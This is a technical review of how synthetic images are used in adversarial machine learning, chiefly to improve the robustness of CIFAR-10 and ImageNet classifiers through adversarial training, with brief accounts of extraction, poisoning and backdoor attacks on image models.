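# Synthetic data in adversarial machine learning: how it strengthens models and how attackers use it

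## What synthetic data is and how machine-learning models are attacked

Synthetic data is training or query data produced by a model or simulator rather than collected from the world. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learned models and ways to withstand them. Attackers and defenders both use synthetic data, often from the same generator (the model that produces it).

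CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks, used to train and test image classifiers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier whose developers added about a million synthetic images to its training data so that small malicious changes to a picture would fool it less often. Attackers can also use synthetic images to copy a classifier. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, submitted 5,000 of them to a classifier whose internals they treated as hidden, and trained a copy on its answers. Attackers can also generate deceptive pictures directly. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) steers an existing diffusion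 model, without retraining it, toward images that a classifier mislabels.

### What a generator does

Training adjusts a generator's parameters until its outputs have roughly the same statistics as a set of real examples. The generator can then produce as many new examples as its owner can pay for, but they all derive from what it learned in training.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or fake. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the outputs fall into a few types and lack the variety of the real data.

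A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to real images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, often with a text caption guiding each step. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far.

The usual measure of how close generated images come to real ones is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. The calculation starts by feeding the real images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and recording the activity of one of its last layers, a list of numbers that describes what is in each picture. The same happens with 50,000 generated images. Each set then has a mean, $m_w$ for the real images and $m$ for the generated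 ones, and a covariance matrix, $C_w$ or $C$, which records how the numbers vary together. The score is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C C_w)^{1/2}\right),$$

and lower is better. With a single number per picture the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. So if real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1: the average is perfect and the variety is too small.

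FID doesn't measure whether labels are correct. A set of frog pictures labeled "ship" gets the same score as the same pictures labeled "frog", but a classifier trained on the mislabeled set would learn to classify frogs as ships. Developers therefore often have another model assign each synthetic example a label, called a pseudo-label.

Synthetic records can also leak facts about the real records used to generate them. In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) argue that generating synthetic data does not by itself make personal data anonymous, because an attacker may still infer whether someone's record was in the training set, deduce a missing attribute or reconstruct the record. This report does not cover these privacy risks, which have their own literature.

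### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made so that a model gets it wrong. In image research it is usually a real photograph plus a change too small to matter to a person. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which makes 3,072 numbers. The standard rule lets the attacker change every one of them by at most 8, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Software usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and for that reason papers write the limit as 8/255, about 0.031. The largest single change in such a list of numbers is its $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") norm. If $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change and $f(x)_c$ the classifier's score for class $c$, then the attack succeeds when

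$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 8/255.$$

Researchers also use an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the straight-line length of the whole change, commonly at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The two rules permit different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ rule allows, gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ limit. Under the $\ell_2$ rule, an attacker could change a single value by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ rule forbids.

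A threat model states what the attacker knows and may change, and a claim of robustness means little without one. Croce and colleagues call resistance to these small changes necessary but not sufficient. Real attackers do not keep to the 8/255 rule. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. The investigators identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. The rule cannot be applied to some generated attacks, such as the images in *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), because they correspond to no particular real photograph and there is no original from which to measure a distance.

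A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients. For an image, the gradient gives, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the model's loss (a numerical measure of its error) would rise if that value went up slightly. The attacker can use this to choose which values to change. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the predicted label. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge; they may know the architecture but not the parameters, for example.

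Black-box attackers cannot access the model's gradient, so they mainly use one of two methods. They can query the model repeatedly to search for an input that fools it, which typically takes recent methods fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Or they can train a substitute model, compute a white-box attack on it and submit the result to the real target. This second method, called a transfer attack, works because models that learn the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries. Shi and colleagues also used the copy they trained as a substitute for transfer attacks.

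### Extraction, poisoning and backdoors

An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged. In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model by training another one on its answers to queries. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so they settle for one that performs similarly on the task. Extraction overlaps with distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), with or without permission.

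To copy a model by extraction, an attacker must send it inputs, but seldom has the original training data. A generator can produce synthetic inputs instead. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) trains the generator during the attack to produce images on which the copy and the original give different outputs, because those are the images the copy can still learn from.

Data poisoning happens before or during training. The attacker plants training examples that change what the model learns, either to worsen its overall performance or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs. Spammers have tried this on Gmail's filter by sending millions of emails in the hope that the filter would learn from them. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the examples and someone else labels them, which is harder for the attacker but more realistic.

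A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a target class, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. Routine accuracy tests tend to reveal poisoning that lowers a model's general performance, but they can miss a backdoor because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

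One of these attacks can make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, that an attacker who extracts a model can use the copy to craft adversarial examples, while a backdoor can make later extraction less effective.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

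$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. The algorithm computes the gradient at the current image, moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. If a value starts at 120 with an upper limit of 128, the step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step.

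Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson: the model trains on inputs that an attack alters during training, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M_\theta(x,y)\big], \qquad M_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

In the inner maximum, $M_\theta$, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the current model's loss the most. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images and labels. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, it runs PGD on every image against the current model, then updates the parameters on the altered images. The attacks must be recomputed for each batch because every update changes the model's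 weak points.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, but Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close enough. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

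Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image adds ten passes through the network for every ordinary training pass. It also requires a larger network than training on unaltered images alone, and it usually lowers accuracy on those images. The formula averages over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$, but a developer has only a sample to train on, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 images. Generated images can enlarge that sample if they resemble $\mathcal{D}$ and carry the correct label $y$.

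### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and an attack then breaks 3,000 of those, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 60%. The 60% is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack might have broken more. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is, and many defences have failed once they were attacked properly.

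*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can overestimate a classifier's robustness. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant doesn't change their order, so every decision stays the same. But it can push the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the classifier appears robust. On one published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

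Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

1. Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between class scores by another such gap, so that rescaling the scores changes nothing.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.
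4. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each of the four attacks runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tried the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it to compare models.

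RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack. It covers CIFAR-10, the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs for which the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 4/255. Its maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence, and publish the lowest robust accuracy found for each model. They exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, whose answers vary at random or which run an optimisation loop on every input, because these features often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust. This rules out defences that pass each input through a randomised generator before classifying it.

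The leaderboard also marks which models used extra training data, because extra data gives a clear advantage. It lists the classifier trained on the million synthetic images as using no extra data.

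## Training image classifiers on attacked copies of generated images

Adversarial training needs more examples than ordinary training. Developers first added extra photographs and later added generated images, which they attack during training the same way they attack real ones.

### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a very simple kind of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The average example of class $y$ is $y\mu$, where the entries of $\mu$ are about 1 in size, and random noise with a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$ is added to every number. All $d$ numbers together predict the class well, even though any single one predicts it poorly. The classifier averages its $n$ training examples to get the weights $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i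 y_i x_i$, and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. One training example is enough to bring its error rate down to 1% with high probability.

An attacker who may change every number by $\varepsilon$ can shift $w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. When $n$ is small, noise left over from the training examples dominates the weights, and each one is about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ in size. The attack then shifts the score by about $\varepsilon d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, while the real difference between the classes contributes about $d$. Leaving out constants, the classifier withstands the attack when

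$$d > \varepsilon\, d \cdot \frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

More examples average the noise out of the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning method has a robust error close to one half, about the same as guessing. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, calls the difference between the number of examples needed for robust accuracy and for ordinary accuracy the sample complexity gap. For an attack of fixed size, the gap grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, since each image has 3,072 numbers.

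That figure can't be applied directly to CIFAR-10, because the size of the gap depends on the data and photographs are not distributed like two Gaussian clouds. In a second model, where every number is either $+1$ or $-1$, Schmidt and colleagues found that a classifier that first rounds each number in the input back to $\pm 1$ needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. They think this is why MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, had proved fairly easy to defend. CIFAR-10 was harder. Their adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so the failure to generalise was mainly in robustness.

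### Extra photographs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, pointed out that robustness depends largely on a classifier giving the same answer throughout a small region around each image. Training for this doesn't inherently require labels, and an ordinary classifier, though easy to fool, is accurate enough on unaltered images to label new ones. In the Gaussian model above, they proved that a learner with just enough labelled examples for ordinary accuracy can reach high robust accuracy by pseudo-labelling additional examples, all of them unlabelled. The method still works when some of the extra data is irrelevant, but it needs more examples. If only half of the extra data belongs to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in all.

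Their procedure, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled ones, and then trains a second classifier on everything with a robust loss. The loss is a version of TRADES, which most of the later experiments also use:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

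The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises the largest change in the classifier's output probabilities $p_\theta$ that any permitted alteration $x'$ can cause. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness and less on clean accuracy.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10's own hand-labelled images were taken from. Under the strongest attack they tried, their classifier got 62.5% of test images right, compared with 55.4% for an earlier TRADES model trained without the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. The extra images improved robustness only because the classifier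 was trained on attacked copies of them. When Carmon and colleagues ran ordinary self-training on the same 550,000 images, without attacks, the resulting classifier got 96.4% of unaltered test images right and none of the attacked ones.

Labelling the additional images made little difference to robustness. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, 531,000 additional images with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found, independently, that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

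However, photographs like these are not always available. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures.

### Generating the extra images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, kept the outline of robust self-training and replaced the extra photographs with generated images. Their generator learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so no new photographs entered at any stage. The method runs as follows:

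1. Train a generator on the 50,000 images, and separately train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on them. The best generator was DDPM, an early diffusion model, which here produced images without being given a class. The classifier was right on 95.68% of test images.
2. Sample new images from the generator, typically 100,000 for each of the ten classes.
3. Have the ordinary classifier pseudo-label each new image.
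4. Train the robust classifier on batches that mix real and generated images, with PGD altering every image in the batch.

Written out, the last step is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

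Both halves use the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training. The first uses images and labels from the training set. The second uses images from the generator's distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, which the non-robust classifier $f_{\mathrm{NR}}$ labels before the attack alters them. The mixing factor $\alpha$ (not the PGD step size) sets the share of real data. At $\alpha = 0.3$, a batch of 1,000 images has 300 real and 700 generated images.

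The main comparison used WRN-70-16, a wide residual network with 267 million parameters. Trained on real images alone, it classified 57.14% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. A million generated images raised this robust accuracy to 63.58%, and using 100 million and training five times as long raised it to 66.10%. The larger run also raised accuracy on unattacked images, from 85.29% with real images alone to 88.74%. Attacks still made the resulting network misclassify 2,264 test images that it otherwise classified correctly.

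The best earlier network trained with extra photographs had scored 65.87%, so generated images had now matched extra photographs. Gowal and colleagues tested with AutoAttack plus one further attack. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, found no failures that the gradient-based parts had missed, so it is unlikely that the network seemed robust only because its gradients were unhelpful to attackers.

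On ImageNet the gain was much smaller. Five million generated images raised a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30% after 200 passes through the data, and a smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.18 points. ImageNet already has about 1.2 million training images, so data is less scarce there.

### When the method works

Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on generated images would give a classifier as robust as training on the true distribution. For a classifier of unlimited capacity, three are enough:

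- The labeller must be right on every realistic image.
- The generator must not produce images that are adversarial to the labeller, meaning images within the permitted distance of a realistic one to which the labeller gives a different answer. Such a sample would put a conflicting label right beside a realistic image.
- The generator must cover the realistic images: every region of them must have some chance, however small, of turning up in a sample.

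The second condition is easy to meet in practice. Even strong black-box attacks need many queries to find an adversarial example, so random sampling will rarely produce one. For a classifier with limited capacity, a stricter condition replaces the last two. The generator's distribution must match the true one, because fitting unrealistic images leaves the classifier less capacity for realistic ones.

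These conditions are sufficient, but real systems that fall short of them still get some of the benefit. When Gowal and colleagues used a labeller with only 74.47% accuracy, which gets about one label in four wrong, the generated images still helped. WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%, compared with 63.58% for the usual labeller and the same number of generated images.

To test coverage, they treated images from BigGAN, a GAN, as the real data. Blurry, noise-like images made up 99% of the training data, and the remaining 1% came from BigGAN, at first from none of its classes and eventually from all ten. Robustness on new BigGAN images improved as more classes were included, and it improved far more for large networks. With all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the much smaller ResNet-18. A large network could apparently learn from the useful 1% despite the noise-like images.

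### Blurry images and good ones

The blurry images came from an experiment by Gowal and colleagues to see how crude a generator could be and still help. For each class, they compressed the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each and computed the mean and covariance of those numbers. They then drew random points from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance and converted them into pictures. The results are colourful smears with an FID of 117.62, compared with 3.15 for the DDPM images. Even so, adding a million of the smears to the training data raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10, a network with 36 million parameters, by 0.93 points when 80% of the images in each batch were real.

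The gain of 0.93 points, or 93 test images in 10,000, is small but probably more than luck, since ten training runs on real images alone averaged 54.44% with a spread of 0.39 points. Robust accuracy rose at every share of real images between 50% and 90%. It dropped when less than half the images were real, as the theory predicts for a classifier of limited capacity.

The smears help because they are varied and don't duplicate the training set. Standard augmentations are less varied and stay closer to the training images. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training images, and 90% of its outputs had a training image as their nearest neighbour in the feature space of the Inception network, compared with 0.13% of the smears. Earlier work had found that mixup improves robust accuracy no more than simple cropping and flipping do.

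Gowal and colleagues compared five sources in this way. Coverage in the table is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that were the nearest match for at least one of 10,000 generated images. Even a perfect generator would score below 100%, because some test images always go unmatched by chance. Two random sets of points drawn from the same uniform distribution score about 56%.

| Source of the million added images | FID | Coverage of test images | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
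|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit for each class | 117.62 | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 (GAN) | 2.57 | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion model) | 3.15 | 49.10% | 60.73% |

Robust accuracy rises with coverage throughout the table. Ranking by FID would have put StyleGAN2 first. But Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that distances in Inception's feature space are a rough measure, and the coverage of the top two differs by less than a point.

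The best mixture is very different with better images. Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). They varied the share of generated images for one of these networks, ViT-B/2, using 50 million diffusion images. They tested these models with 40-step PGD to save computing time, so the robust accuracy figures below are not comparable with AutoAttack results.

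| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The best mixture was 90% generated images, but it beat generated images alone by only 21 test images in 10,000, which could easily be chance. Replacing a tenth of the real images with generated ones made a much larger difference, raising robust accuracy by nearly 6 points and clean accuracy by nearly 12.

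Raising the share of real images makes the training data more realistic, but the data then adds less to what the original set already contains. The smeared Gaussian images are so unrealistic that the classifier needs mostly real images to compensate. Diffusion images are more realistic, so the classifier has little lost realism to make up for.

Adding generated images also reduces how often a network trains on the same photograph. Wu and colleagues took their images and much of their training recipe from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which defines an epoch as 50,000 images, regardless of how many are generated. A run of 1,000 epochs therefore uses 50 million images. The network trains on each photograph 1,000 times if all the data is real, but only 100 times if 90% is generated, and most of the images are then new. Vision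 transformers easily overfit small training sets, and Wu and colleagues give this as the reason the transformers did best with a high share of generated images. Wide residual networks did best with about 80%.

The paper's strongest model, ViT-L/2, has 302 million parameters and trained for 10,000 epochs. It reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, although another table in the paper gives the AutoAttack figure as 74.94%. The same network had reached 72.17% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, so the longer training added about 2.8 percentage points.

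### Choosing and steering the samples

A developer who can generate images without limit can afford to discard some. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, looked for a principled way to choose, first among generators and then among individual images. They defined the average robustness of a classifier $h$ on a distribution $D$, written $\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)$, as the mean distance from an example to the nearest point that $h$ gets wrong. If $\tilde{D}$ is the generator's distribution and both have the same mix of classes, then

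$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde{D}).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated images of each class must be moved to turn them into the real images of that class. The bound holds because if a generated image is 10 units from the nearest error and its real counterpart is 3 units from the generated image, then the real image is at least 7 units from that error.

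This distance is hard to compute from samples of images, so Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute. An ordinary classifier can tell generated CIFAR-10 images from real ones almost perfectly, whichever generator made them and even when people can't, so its accuracy doesn't show which generator's images are closer to real ones. The team therefore trained discriminators to tell the two kinds apart while an attacker altered the images, and measured how quickly accuracy fell towards 50% as the attacker was allowed larger changes. They call the area between this accuracy curve and the 50% line ARC. A small ARC means that tiny changes are enough to make the two kinds indistinguishable.

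They then trained a small network adversarially on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images, and tested it on real ones. DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, more than the 48.7% from the 50,000 real training images. StyleGAN images gave 45.0%, despite a slightly better FID (2.92 against 3.17). Unlike FID, ARC ranked all seven generators correctly. Seven generators is a small sample, though. ARC also takes a lot of computing, since each point on the curve needs another round of adversarial training.

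The same discriminators can score single images. Sehwag and colleagues generated 15 million images and kept the 10 million that a robust discriminator scored as most realistic. Compared with random selection, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 0.5 points in one threat model and 0.2 in the other. These gains were small next to the 7.5 points that their DDPM images as a whole had added to a WRN-34-10, bringing it to 60.6% under AutoAttack. The model that Carmon and colleagues had trained with 500,000 extra photographs scores 59.53% on the same test.

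Researchers can also steer the generator instead of filtering its output. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) returned to the Gaussian model and placed the synthetic classes further apart than the real ones, with means at $\pm c\mu$ instead of $\pm\mu$. The number of synthetic examples sufficient for high robust accuracy then falls in proportion to $1/c$. In simulations with $c = 1.5$, classifiers trained only on this synthetic data beat classifiers trained on samples from the true distribution, by 83.4% to 82.4% at the larger of two sample sizes.

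To apply this to images, they added a term to each denoising step that pushes an image's features away from those of other images in the batch. The gains on CIFAR-10 were slight. Training on a million plain diffusion images had already raised robust accuracy from 50.42% to 59.03% with DDPM and 59.85% with DDIM, a faster way of sampling from the same model. Adding the term raised these figures to 59.74% and 59.99%. With 50,000 images, the guided DDPM samples did slightly worse than the plain ones. More efficient ways to use each image would still help, because generating 100 million of them with DDPM takes more than 99 days of GPU time, according to Ouyang and colleagues.

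### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues made a simpler change, replacing DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model that needs only about 20 denoising steps. EDM has an FID of 1.97 against DDPM's 3.17, though people can't see the difference. With this change, WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.59 points above Gowal and colleagues' best network, and 93.25% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy reached 42.67%, 8 points above the previous record for training without extra real data.

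A WRN-28-10 trained on one million of the new images scored 63.35%, almost the same as the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues had obtained with 100 million DDPM images and five times as many epochs.

Image quality may not explain all of this, because the images were also labelled and filtered differently. Wang and colleagues used a version of EDM that generates images of a requested class, so they used that class as the label. Gowal and colleagues had labelled DDPM's images afterwards with a classifier that was wrong on about 4% of test images. For the one-million set, Wang and colleagues also generated 5 million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top fifth in each class. Gowal and colleagues had not filtered their DDPM images. Wang and colleagues didn't filter their sets of more than a million images either, so selection can't explain the 70.69%, but it may explain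 some of the efficiency.

In their experiments on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the gain depended heavily on the generator's own training data. A million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, it rose to 31.30%. Most of this larger gain probably came from the additional real photographs used to train the generator.

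### Borrowing the generator's internal representations

All of these methods use only the images that a diffusion model produces. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the model's representations, which are lists of numbers in its middle layers that describe an image's content while the model removes noise from it. A simple classifier that takes these representations as input resists small attacks better than an ordinarily trained network, but much less well than an adversarially trained one.

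Their method adds a second goal to adversarial training. For each training image, they add a little noise and record the representation $h^{\mathrm{DR}}$ that a frozen diffusion model computes from it. The classifier receives the attacked version $\hat{x}$ of the same image and computes a representation $h^{\mathrm{CLS}}_{\hat{x}}$ of its own. A small extra network $g$ translates between the two formats, and the training rewards similarity:

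$$L = L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}\big(g(h^{\mathrm{CLS}}_{\hat{x}}),\, h^{\mathrm{DR}}\big).$$

$L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, sim is cosine similarity and $\lambda$ is 1.2. The classifier learns to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the unattacked one. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model and needs no more compute than before.

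On CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255, the results were:

| Network | Generated images | Clean / robust accuracy without alignment | Clean / robust accuracy with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21% / 66.41% | 93.26% / 67.68% |
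| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |

Alignment helped in every row, but by much less than the generated images did. For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues began with networks that had already learned from large image collections and generated 4 million pictures. The limit was 4/255, and each cell again gives clean and then robust accuracy:

| Network | Real images only | Alignment added | Generated images added | Both added |
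|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.91% / 49.40% | 74.53% / 51.77% | 74.40% / 54.34% | 76.30% / 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.75% / 51.62% | 76.23% / 52.95% | 74.67% / 54.88% | 76.86% / 55.53% |

Generated images alone added 4.94 and 3.26 percentage points of robust accuracy here, more than the 0.86 that Gowal and colleagues found on ImageNet in 2021, though they used a different generator and different classifiers. But under an $\ell_2$ attack, which the training had not included, the generated images lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 53.26% to 50.75%, and alignment raised it to 55.81%.

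The benefit seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate images. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images and used its representations as the target, the score of the WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, which is lower than with no alignment.

### Why generated images help

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the generator is trained only on the 50,000 images already available to the classifier, but it can supply many more plausible images that lie between and around the real ones. These extra images help against robust overfitting, a problem in adversarial training where robust accuracy on test images starts to fall as training continues, even though the training loss keeps dropping and clean accuracy holds steady. Wang and colleagues report that EDM images eliminate this decline and narrow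 the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Because the network rarely trains on the same image twice, it has little chance to memorise its answers to particular attacked images.

Robustness on real images depends on which generator made the training images, as well as on how many there are. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 network only on generated images, then tested it on the CIFAR-10 test set and on fresh images from the same generator. With a million DDPM images, robust accuracy was 5.74 points lower on the real test images than on the fresh generated ones. With BigGAN images, the difference was 51.61 points. The network had become very robust on BigGAN's narrow range of pictures, but little of that robustness carried over to photographs.

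It is less clear whether image quality is the main cause. Wang and colleagues' change of generator is the best evidence that it is. Huang and colleagues doubt it because of how classifiers use their internal representations. They counted the independent directions in a WRN-28-10's representation needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Training on real images gave 14, and adding generated images reduced this to 11. Alignment without generated images raised it to 42. Generated images therefore seem to concentrate the information about classes, which Huang and colleagues connect with an earlier finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They suggest investigating whether generated images help more because they are clear examples of their class than because they are realistic, but they have not tested this directly.

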